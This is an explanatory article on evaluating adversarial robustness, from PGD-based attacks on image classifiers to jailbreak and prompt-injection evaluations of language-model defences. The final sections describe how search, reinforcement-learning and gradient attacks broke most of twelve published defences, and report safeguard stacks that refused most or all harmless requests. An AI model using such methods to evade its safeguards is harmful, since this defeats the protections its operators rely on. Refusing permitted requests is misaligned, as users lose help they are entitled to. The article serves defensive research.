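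On Tiny ImageNet, the public pairing model looked more robust than the adversarially trained one under the short run, but under the strongest attack its accuracy was less than a quarter of the other model's. The short run took ten steps of size 2 with a budget of 16, too few to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other, which takes 16 steps. The longer run took 400 steps of size 4, and the last column adds 100 starting points.

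The strongest MNIST attack used 200 steps from each of 10,000 starting points, or two million gradients for each surviving image. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses for individual images and found that PGD could break some images from only a few of those points. An attack that estimates gradients from loss values alone had the same problem, leaving the logit-squeezing model with 54.1% accuracy when run from one starting point.

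Pairing may still have some value. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255, a model with pairing and no other adversarial training kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, versus 7.3% for a model trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether gains like this were real or came from a loss surface that was still hard to search. On Tiny ImageNet, adding pairing to adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

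#### The MNIST network

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, whose first layer ignores pixel values below certain thresholds, is a much milder exception. If the threshold is 0.2 and the budget is 0.3, changing a black pixel (value 0) has no effect on the network until the pixel passes 0.2. Its gradient is therefore zero and PGD doesn't change it, although raising it to 0.3 might help the attacker. A random start raises only about one black pixel in six above the threshold, and each restart raises a different selection. If the threshold were 0.4, no permitted change to a black pixel would have any effect, and the network would be truly robust to those changes.

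This may be why restarts matter more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST model lost 4.7 points of accuracy when they increased the number of starting points from one to 10,000. Mądry and colleagues measured 89.3% accuracy on the original network with 20 starting points, and Square Attack later lowered that to 88.56%. An evaluator who used only a few restarts would have overestimated the network's robustness by more.

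### PGD needs a different loss

Many variants of adversarial training, including TRADES, change the training loss but not the network. MART, like TRADES, penalises differences between predictions on clean and attacked images, but gives more weight to images the model gets wrong. GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. Such losses can change how confident a model is without moving its decision boundary much, and PGD with cross-entropy is sensitive to confidence.

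In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the same architecture with several of these losses. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. In consistency training, the network learns to make similar predictions on attacked versions of two differently cropped or recoloured copies of an image.

| Training method | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Difference |
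|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 50.34% | 46.74% | 3.60 |
| Consistency training | 51.68% | 47.72% | 3.96 |
| TRADES | 51.88% | 47.62% | 4.26 |
| MART | 52.83% | 46.70% | 6.13 |

MART appears to improve on ordinary training by 2.5 points under PGD, but the improvement disappears under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger network and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. In all six combinations of network and dataset, the difference between PGD and AutoAttack was larger for TRADES than for ordinary training, and larger still for MART. Consistency training stayed within 0.4 points of ordinary training. Wang and colleagues may have widened the differences by keeping the version from each training run with the highest accuracy under ten steps of PGD, which favours any version whose gradients happen to mislead PGD.

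There is less evidence on GAIRAT. Wang and colleagues list a GAIRAT network with 33.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, 13 points below their ordinary adversarially trained network, but they took the figure from another paper and give no PGD result for it. The figure suggests that reweighting can make a model much less robust, but it doesn't show how much PGD would overestimate such a model's robustness.

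For models like these, an evaluator can replace cross-entropy with the margin loss or target each wrong class in turn. On the TRADES model that Croce and Hein tested, changing to the margin loss alone closed about half the gap between PGD and AutoAttack. Another option is to keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits first:

$$L_{\text{CE}}\left(\frac{z}{z_{(1)}-z_{(2)}},\,y\right),$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two highest logits and the attack treats their difference as a constant when it computes the gradient. Whether the model's leading class is ahead by 0.01 or by 500, its lead after rescaling is exactly 1. With two classes, the other class then has a probability of about 27%, which leaves plenty of gradient. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, describe earlier work in which 100 steps with this loss gave results comparable to AutoAttack's.

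Asymmetrical adversarial training also needs a new loss, but because of how it turns scores into labels. One version, called the generative classifier, picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers' attack used the inconsistent loss described earlier, which ignores the true class's score. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class $t$ and maximised

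$$h_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t}h_i(x'),$$

where $h_i$ is the score from detector $i$. Once class $t$ was slightly ahead, they maximised $h_t$ alone so that the classifier would not reject the image.

An attack with 100 steps for each target class cut accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. Using 200 steps and ten restarts lowered it by only one more point. Tramèr and colleagues think the weakness may come from the training, which teaches the detectors for the wrong classes to give attacked images low scores but doesn't teach the detector for the true class to keep giving them a high one.

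### An added component calls for a new attack

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that gives the network a second, "dummy" output for every class. They had noticed that certain CIFAR-10 images, up to 40% of them, fool networks trained by many different methods, and concluded that requiring a network to put an attacked image in the same class as the original is too strict. Their CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs. Training assigns an attacked picture of a cat to "dummy cat" and a clean one mostly to "cat", with a quarter of the weight on "dummy cat". At test time, the defence counts both outputs as "cat".

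Adding dummy classes to ordinary PGD training reportedly raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. But on an image of a cat, PGD and AutoAttack push the network towards any output other than "cat", and the easiest one to reach is usually "dummy cat", which the defence turns back into "cat".

Tramèr and colleagues would call the attack's loss inconsistent. Suppose one permitted change to the image gives logits of 4 for "cat", 7 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog", and another gives 4, 3 and 4.5. If no other outputs matter, the cross-entropy loss for "cat" is 3.05 after the first change and 1.10 after the second. PGD tries to maximise this loss, so it would select the first change, although only the second makes the defence output "dog".

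With $K$ real classes, and the dummy for class $y$ numbered $y+K$, an attack succeeds only if

$$\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}}z_i>\max\left(z_y,\,z_{y+K}\right).$$

Yu and colleagues built an attack for this condition. It maximises

$$w\,L_{\text{CE}}(\tilde z,\,y)+(1-w)\,L_{\text{CE}}(\tilde z,\,y+K),\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}},$$

where $\tilde z$ stands for the rescaled logits described above. The weight $w$ is near 1 when "cat" is well ahead of "dummy cat" and near 0 when it is well behind, so the attack concentrates on whichever of the two is higher. The constant $c$ controls how sharply it switches. A value of about 2 worked best on the main model, and a nearly instant switch worked less well. The rest of the attack is PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size.

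The table compares the results on CIFAR-10. The last column gives accuracy under a version of the new attack that uses 1,000 steps and includes targeted runs:

| Training method | Without dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| Consistency training | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
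| MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |

If AutoAttack's figures for the networks without dummy classes are roughly right, the dummy classes made all three networks less robust, by 7 to 17 points. On the first network, an untargeted run of the new attack beat AutoAttack's result within three steps. A chart caption in the same paper gives slightly different figures for that network, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 26.42% under the new attack, but they support the same conclusion.

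An evaluator could probably get much of the new attack's effect by combining each pair of outputs into one score, the higher of the two, and running ordinary PGD against each wrong class of the combined network.

ME-Net adds a step that randomly masks the image and then reconstructs it. PGD with 200 steps, using BPDA to get past the reconstruction, left the adversarially trained version with 50% accuracy, in line with its designers' results. The designers had also tried restarts, but Tramèr and colleagues note that restarts usually do little if every gradient depends on a single random draw. Averaging each gradient over 40 draws reduced accuracy to 32%. The adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network also needs more than PGD.

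### When a failure doesn't count against the original test

A model can also fail against an attack its designers never claimed it would withstand. The ordinary adversarially trained network of Wang and colleagues kept 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, the perturbation budget used in its training, but 13.70% at 16/255 and 0.39% at 32/255. The lower figures are useful to anyone who expects larger perturbations, but they don't suggest that the test at 8/255 was weak.

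For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues attacked each of their thirteen defences only within its designers' own threat model. When Engstrom and colleagues evaluated logit pairing, an untargeted attack reduced the public model's accuracy to 0.1%, but they kept this result separate because the designers had claimed robustness only to targeted attacks. The model's 0.6% accuracy under targeted attack contradicts that claim.

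Dummy classes are a harder case, because Wang and colleagues assume the attacker does not know which dummy class is paired with which real class. They argue that white-box knowledge covers the architecture, weights, gradients and training data, but not a step applied after the network produces its outputs. They also point out that a designer could number the dummy classes in any order. Under their definition of white-box knowledge, the attack by Yu and colleagues is outside the threat model.

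That is a weak justification for the 58.61%. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker could work out the pairing by querying the model. Anyone with the weights could run PGD on a few pictures of cats and see which extra output the perturbed pictures activate. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to depend on a secret only if nobody can extract the secret by querying, and this defence doesn't meet that condition.

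Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could avoid the dummy classes by aiming for a different class. Accuracy was about 70% under these targeted attacks, compared with 65.10% under the untargeted one. But each targeted attack took ten steps towards a single randomly chosen class, which is often much harder to reach than the nearest wrong one. Attacking every wrong class would have been a fairer test, and the attacker could have learned anything it needed to know about the pairing from a few queries.

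## How should an evaluator check that the attack was strong enough?

Evaluators can often tell that an attack is too weak without having a better one. Some results are impossible for an attack that always finds an adversarial example when one exists. For example, its success rate can't fall as the perturbation budget grows. If an evaluator sees one of these impossible results, either the attack is faulty or the model masks its gradients. Carlini and colleagues collected many such checks in their 2019 guidelines, and later researchers automated some of them.

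### What the basic checks catch and miss

PGD should fool the model on more images than FGSM, which takes only one step. If it fools the model on fewer, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single image. The loss should improve at nearly every step, and a smaller step size may help if it doesn't. These checks catch coding errors and bad step sizes, but both attacks use the same gradients, so misleading gradients can make both fail.

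A smooth loss curve is also weak evidence that the attack ended near the maximum loss. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 clothing images for each of several small networks. Adversarially trained networks with different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similar gradient consistency from step to step. The step at which the predicted label first changed distinguished them better.

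The attack's success rate should rise with $\varepsilon$, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any CIFAR-10 image into the same grey square, so accuracy can be at most 10%. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so the success rate should reach 100%. But an attack that passes this check may still miss many adversarial examples at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, where they are much rarer.

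Doubling the number of steps shows whether the attack has converged. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255, though they cite another evaluation that needed a million steps. An attack that has converged can still miss adversarial examples, as PGD did on the pre-trained network of Hendrycks and colleagues.

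A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so gradient attacks should do at least as well as gradient-free and transfer attacks. The evaluator should compare them image by image. Suppose PGD breaks 4,000 images and a gradient-free attack breaks 3,000, including 300 that PGD did not break. PGD has the higher total, but it missed adversarial examples for at least those 300 images.

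This check would have exposed the problem with k-WTA, which kept 39.99% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 20.44% under Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack. But it can miss large errors. Croce and Hein tested a 2019 model by Wang and Zhang that kept 59.09% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 64.22% under Square Attack. The model passes the check because the gradient attack was stronger, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 29.35%.

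Some black-box attacks need more than 100,000 queries per image, and most do badly against models that make random choices. Transfer attacks depend on the source network, which Carlini and colleagues say should be as similar as possible to the target and trained on the same data. They also recommend trying at least 10,000 random changes per image, since PGD should find any adversarial example that random search finds.

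Plotting the loss around an image can help explain a failed check. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* plotted the loss again with the defence's random choices held fixed. The loss surface became much smoother but still had a significant local minimum, so randomness caused only part of the problem.

### Why a checklist can't settle the question

Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They included each item because it would have exposed flaws in the evaluations of defences they knew to be broken. They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and they note that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, does not. They don't say which items it fails, but later results suggest that one may be the check that gradient-free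 attacks do no better than gradient attacks, since Square Attack beats the gradient attacks on the MNIST network. That network is still highly robust, so a failed check is a reason to investigate, not proof that the defence is weak.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises researchers who treat five common signs of gradient masking as a complete test, and presents a defence that passes the test despite masking gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that such checks mostly give yes-or-no answers, and proposes measuring how much masking there is.

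### Six indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates part of this checking. It defines six warning signs that a program can compute and matches each to a likely remedy.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10%, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random changes |
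| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real defence | A better stand-in or loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation budget | A different loss |

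The evaluator computes the first two on a few images before the main attack, because bad gradients would make that attack useless. The next three come from the main attack, and the last requires a separate run.

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences with flawed evaluations, using 100 images for each. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. Applying the remedies reduced the defences' accuracy, which had ranged from 32% to 95%, to at most 9%. One defence, an ensemble of diverse networks, had been tested with only ten steps of PGD, and increasing this to 100 steps reduced its accuracy from 48% to 0%.

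On k-WTA, the original attack had found adversarial examples for 23% of the images but failed to return them. The PGD implementations in four widely used software libraries had the same fault. The remedies lowered k-WTA's accuracy from 67% to 9%, but two indicators still triggered. They did so correctly, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of the k-WTA networks they tested to almost zero.

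The experiments also show why an evaluator should try two losses. Defensive distillation had 99% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% with the DLR loss. Cross-entropy was the stronger choice against one detector from Turning a Weakness into a Strength, leaving 3% accuracy compared with 68% for DLR.

The indicators can miss the most common errors in tests of adversarially trained networks. For example, an ordinary adversarially trained network kept 48% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and triggered none of the indicators. This was probably the ResNet-50 on which Croce and Hein found that even APGD with cross-entropy overestimates accuracy by about 2.5 points. Pintor and colleagues themselves warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator triggers.

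The indicators may also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six published robust models, and the unconstrained attack failed on some of the ten images they tried for each. Their conclusion that all six evaluations are unreliable seems too strong, because the number of failures doesn't track the size of the error at 8/255. With cross-entropy, the unconstrained attack failed on four images for a model trained with extra unlabelled data and on two for the MMA model. For what appear to be the same models, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than under APGD with cross-entropy by 2.2 points for the model trained with extra data and 8.7 points for MMA.

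### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack on a problem with a known answer. They alter the defended network so that every test image has an adversarial example, then check whether the attack finds it. For each image, the test works as follows:

1. Draw 999 random changes from inside the budget, and one planted change that moves every pixel value by the full $\varepsilon$.
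2. Run the original image and the changed ones through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new final layer with two classes. It must give the planted image one label and all the others the other label. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Attack the new network, starting from the original image.

The new network keeps nearly all of the defence, including whatever makes its gradients hard to use. Zimmermann and colleagues rescale the new layer so its logits have the same range as the original's. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. They also run a random attack. If it does nearly as well as the attack being tested, the test is too easy to be informative, and the evaluator can make it harder by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted image.

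Zimmermann and colleagues tried the test on thirteen published defences whose evaluations had been too weak, and eleven of the original attacks failed it. One of these attacks found the planted example only 4% of the time because a bug in the evaluation code let the network's batch normalisation statistics change during the attack. After they fixed the bug and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75, the attack found the planted example every time, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

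The two weak evaluations that passed the test did so for different reasons. In one, the attack was fine, but the evaluation code made it move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label. This sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't detect this because its two-class network labels every original image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

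Detectors need two versions of the test. In the first, the attack must find a planted image that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything, so in the second version the attack must find an image that the detector rejects.

The test has another limitation for adversarially trained models. Most of PGD's error on these models comes from not targeting each wrong class, but the altered network has only one wrong class. An untargeted attack could therefore pass the test and still overestimate robust accuracy by several percentage points. The test is better at finding broken code and unusable gradients than at measuring errors of this size.

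### A protocol for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier

Suppose a classifier has 85% clean accuracy and its designers claim about 50% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255. On a test set of 10,000 images, the evaluator needs to attack only the 8,500 that the model classifies correctly. If the claim is right, the model should still classify about 5,000 of them correctly under attack. No published standard covers the whole procedure below, and the choice and order of steps are a matter of judgement.

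The evaluator should **inspect the inference code** for detectors, preprocessing, random choices, extra outputs or an unusual rule for turning scores into labels. If the code has any of these, a custom attack is needed, however good the later results look. The evaluator should also confirm that batch normalisation is frozen and that the same image gives the same logits twice, then compute the first two indicators on 100 images.

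The attack's budget must apply to the original pixel values. Many CIFAR-10 models first divide these values by about 0.2, so a budget of 8/255 applied after the division would change the original pixels by only about 1.6/255. The SecML-Torch software tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles* avoids this by putting the division inside the model.

An evaluator should run PGD first with cross-entropy loss and then with the margin loss, taking 100 steps of size 2/255 from each of ten random starts for each loss. The evaluator should save any adversarial example found at any step, and count an image as robust only if no run finds one. SecML-Torch can combine runs this way. It can also keep only the run with the highest cross-entropy loss for each image, but this may discard a successful attack, because a correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one.

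**Run AutoAttack.** Use the standard version with its settings unchanged, so that the result is comparable with published ones.

The evaluator should run FGSM once on every image, which takes only 8,500 gradients. The other checks can use part of the test set. The transfer attack should use a public adversarially trained network with a similar architecture. AutoAttack already includes a gradient-free attack, Square Attack, so the evaluator only has to list the images that it broke and the gradient attacks didn't.

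| Stage | Settings | Approximate gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Two losses, 100 steps, 10 starts | 10 million |
| AutoAttack | Standard version | 10 million, plus 25 million forward passes |
| Doubled steps | Same PGD with 200 steps, 1,000 images | 2 million |
| Accuracy at different budgets | Eight values of $\varepsilon$ from 2/255 to 1, 100 steps, one start, 1,000 images | Up to 0.7 million |
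| Transfer attack | 100 steps on the other network, 5,000 surviving images | 0.5 million |
| Planted examples | Same PGD as the main attack, 512 images | Up to 1 million, plus 0.5 million forward passes |

The total is about 24 million gradients. For comparison, 100 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with seven-step PGD training take about 40 million.

In 2018, Carlini recommended at least ten random starts and 1,000 or more steps. The lower figure of 100 steps is a judgement, based on similar networks for which longer runs have changed the results little, and the doubling check tests it. The image subset sizes are also judgements, except for the 512 images, which follow Zimmermann and colleagues.

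**Decide whether to build a custom attack.** Even if the code contains nothing unusual, any of these results should prompt further investigation:

- Square Attack or the transfer attack breaks more than 25 images that every gradient attack missed.
- Doubling the steps breaks more than five additional images out of 1,000.
- AutoAttack's accuracy is more than five points below PGD's.
- Accuracy rises with $\varepsilon$, exceeds 10% at 128/255, or stays above zero at $\varepsilon$ = 1.
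- PGD finds fewer than 95% of the planted examples.

The 95% threshold comes from Zimmermann and colleagues, and the others are mostly matters of judgement. The first threshold is based on results from the ten adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models described earlier, on which AutoAttack's other attacks broke at most 24 images that its targeted APGD had missed. The third is slightly above the largest gap between cross-entropy PGD and AutoAttack on those models.

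The evaluator should first look for bugs and try longer runs or smaller steps. If these don't fix the problem, a large gap between PGD and AutoAttack suggests a poor loss function, so the evaluator could target each wrong class or rescale the logits. If Square Attack finds many adversarial images that the gradient attacks missed, the gradients are probably misleading, and an attack that estimates the gradient from loss values may work better. If only the unlimited-budget check fails, the result at 8/255 may still be sound, as with the robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested.

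The evaluator should report the result as an upper bound on robust accuracy. The main figure should be the share of all 10,000 images that the model classifies correctly both without an attack and under every attack tried, including transfer and any custom attack. The report should also give the clean accuracy, the threat model, the accuracy under each attack, all the attack settings and the outcome of every check, including any that failed. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks. Publishing the adversarial images with the code and model would let others verify each successful attack with a single forward pass.

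## Does the rule carry over to language models?

PGD works as an adaptive attack on an adversarially trained image classifier because the whole defence is one differentiable network, its gradients lead close to the highest loss, and a high loss usually means a wrong label. An adversarially trained language model can still be a single differentiable network, but the other two conditions mostly fail when the attacker can only send text.

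Most tests of language models use either prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, or jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Evaluators usually report the attack success rate, so a low number is good for the defence.

### Why gradients help less with text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and computes with those. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute an exact gradient with respect to the embeddings. But the attacker can't move a token's embedding a small step along that gradient, because almost none of the nearby points correspond to a token.

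The attacker has to swap whole tokens instead. If the old token has embedding $e$ and the new one $e'$, the gradient predicts that the swap will change the loss by

$$(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e L.$$

Linear predictions like this one are accurate on adversarially trained image classifiers, where they only have to hold for tiny changes. Swapping a token is a large change, and the prediction is often poor. This inaccuracy is a bigger obstacle than the number of possible strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens, far fewer than the $10^{3780}$ images within the usual perturbation budget of a CIFAR-10 image.

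The best-known gradient attack on text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model to test them. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives its query count as 256,000 to optimise 20 tokens (500 steps of 512 queries each). By comparison, a 100-step PGD run on an image computes 100 gradients.

Text attacks also give less consistent results. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran a genetic search, which mutates and selects promising prompts, three times against an undefended 7-billion-parameter model. It succeeded on about 74 of 100 harmful requests. The outcomes of pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.62, which implies that two runs differed on about 15 requests and that a second run would succeed on about seven more. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mahdi and colleagues, using five starting points instead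 of one broke only 0.3% more of the images. Some of the variation in the text results comes from the grading and from the model itself, which gave different responses to 6.3% of identical prompts even with random sampling turned off.

### No small ball and no label

For images, the perturbation budget limits the attacker and also keeps the right answer fixed, since an image of a cat changed by 8/255 per pixel still shows a cat. Text has no obvious equivalent. An evaluator can limit the attacker to adding 20 tokens, but a real attacker can rewrite the whole request or continue the conversation, so a model that withstands every 20-token addition might still fail on a paraphrase.

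Deciding whether an attack succeeded is harder too. Many attacks maximise the probability that the model's response starts by agreeing to the request. This surrogate loss is inconsistent in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues, because a model can start that way and then say nothing harmful. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) saw models produce the target opening and continue with meaningless filler. Evaluators therefore have to check the whole response, and when there are thousands of them, they usually use another language model to do it.

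*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated graders with people. Human labellers read 6,642 responses that one grader had marked as harmful and agreed about only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a balanced subset, four other graders did only slightly better than chance on average. They would probably do better on ordinary output, because this collection leaves out the obvious refusals. But an attack that tries thousands of prompts and keeps whatever the grader marks as harmful will select for the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly record a success, even if the model never produces anything harmful.

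Graders also make the opposite mistake and miss harmful responses. In the layered-safeguards study, one of the two authors labelled 618 responses, most of them chosen because the automated grader had given contradictory verdicts or none. The grader had missed 31% of the responses that the author considered harmful. Anyone can check a claimed adversarial example for an image classifier with a single forward pass, but two careful evaluators can disagree about whether a language model's response is harmful.

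### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The largest adaptive evaluation of language-model defences so far among those discussed here is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in October 2025. They tested twelve defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences add instructions to the model's input or repeat the user's request.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
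- Filters are separate classifiers that check what goes into or comes out of the model.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The team used four families of attack. The gradient attack was GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes an attack, receives the defended system's response, and tries again, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour attacks that scored well. The search attack is a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests changes to the best attempts so far. The human attacks came from more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team picked the attack it thought most likely to work.

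| Kind of defence | Defence | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Above 95% for both |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Prompting | RPO | Gradient | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
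| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | Above 90% for each |
| Filter | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge |

Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The figure for MetaSecAlign was 2%, and a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just exploited flaws in the grader. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them.

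The MELON result gives the most direct comparison with PGD. The search reached a 76% success rate with no information about the defence, and 95% with access to the paper and the code. A general-purpose attack therefore achieved most of the success, as PGD does on adversarially trained classifiers, but knowledge of the defence added 19 percentage points.

On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. The search therefore missed a working attack in nearly a third of those cases. This doesn't show that a typical person would beat the search, because hundreds of people were working on the same problem. Nasr and colleagues say that their automated attacks are less reliable than PGD is on images. They used the gradient attack, the one most similar to PGD, on only one of the twelve defences.

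### Newer evaluations

Companies often put several safeguards around a model, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and attacked each safeguard separately with a genetic search that took it into account. A guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. With any one of the other six, the rate stayed between 65% and 75%.

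They then tried an attack in which a language model rewrites its own prompts, using about a thirtieth as many attempts. It did much worse against the undefended model, succeeding 22% of the time, but it got past the guard model 19% of the time, six times as often as the genetic search. An evaluator who had picked the attack that worked best on the undefended model would have greatly overestimated the guard.

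GCG-style attacks can also mislead an evaluator. One defence filters out text to which a language model assigns low probability. It blocked every prompt with a suffix from a gradient attack but none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. A designer who tested it only against the gradient attack would have reported a perfect defence.

Testing the parts of a stack separately made it look more robust than it was. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the separate attacks suggested that 47% of the harmful requests would get through all six. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled stack, 57% did. With the guard model included, about 2% got through, too few for a useful comparison.

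The full stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 8% for Vicuna alone. When used with Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused every harmless request. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluators need to report refusals of harmless requests, much as image researchers report clean accuracy. The study covers only two small models and single-message attacks, and larger systems may behave differently.

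In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested 21 scenarios in which an attacking language model saw each response before trying again. Its first attempt succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, so an evaluator who allowed one attempt per scenario would have thought the defended models nearly perfect.

### Adversarial training on tokens and on embeddings

The obvious way to copy the image recipe is to run a text attack inside the training loop, as R2D2 (2024) does with GCG. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) calculate that R2D2 needs about 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example, even though it reuses and updates old attacks to save time. They propose changing the embeddings directly instead.

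Suppose $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a safe answer and $\hat y$ a harmful one. The attack adds a change $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token, with $\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$, and tries to make the harmful answer more likely. With the projection written in, each step is

$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi\left(\delta^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_\delta\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta^t)\right)\right),$$

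where $f$ gives the probability of an answer and $x+\delta$ stands for the request with its embeddings changed. This is PGD with embeddings in place of pixels. The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower

$$-\log f(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta),$$

which makes the safe answer more likely under attack and the harmful one less likely. Their first method, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful. The other, CAPO, compares these probabilities with the original model's and needs no such conversations. The budget $\varepsilon$ was between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. Ten attack steps took 20 passes, and the whole training took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

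Training on embeddings made the models more robust to text attacks. PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request, succeeded 40% of the time against the R2D2 model and 10% of the time against a similar model trained with CAT. Fine-tuning one model in the same way but without the attack made it no more robust. Three text attacks failed against a small model trained with CAPO, but each test used only 40 requests, and zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. The attacks were also standard ones that nobody had adapted to the new training.

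A similar method, latent adversarial training (Casper and colleagues, 2024), attacks activations, the numbers that a network's hidden layers compute, instead of embeddings. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) builds on CAT and CAPO by giving harder adversarial examples more weight. MART also reweights examples, for image classifiers, and its apparent gains under PGD disappeared under AutoAttack, which is a reason for caution about the newer method.

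Adversarially trained language models can learn to refuse requests based on their phrasing rather than their harmfulness. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused harmless requests phrased like its training examples, but answered both harmless and harmful ones phrased in another style. Earlier tests did not reveal this because they used the model's chat format when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness.

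Researchers disagree about how far such training generalises. Nasr and colleagues broke all three of the training defences they tested, and compare them to image classifiers trained on fixed or weak perturbations. They argue that only training that optimises attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack it optimises. CAT does this, but the attacks it optimises are small changes to embeddings, while its users need protection from text attacks.

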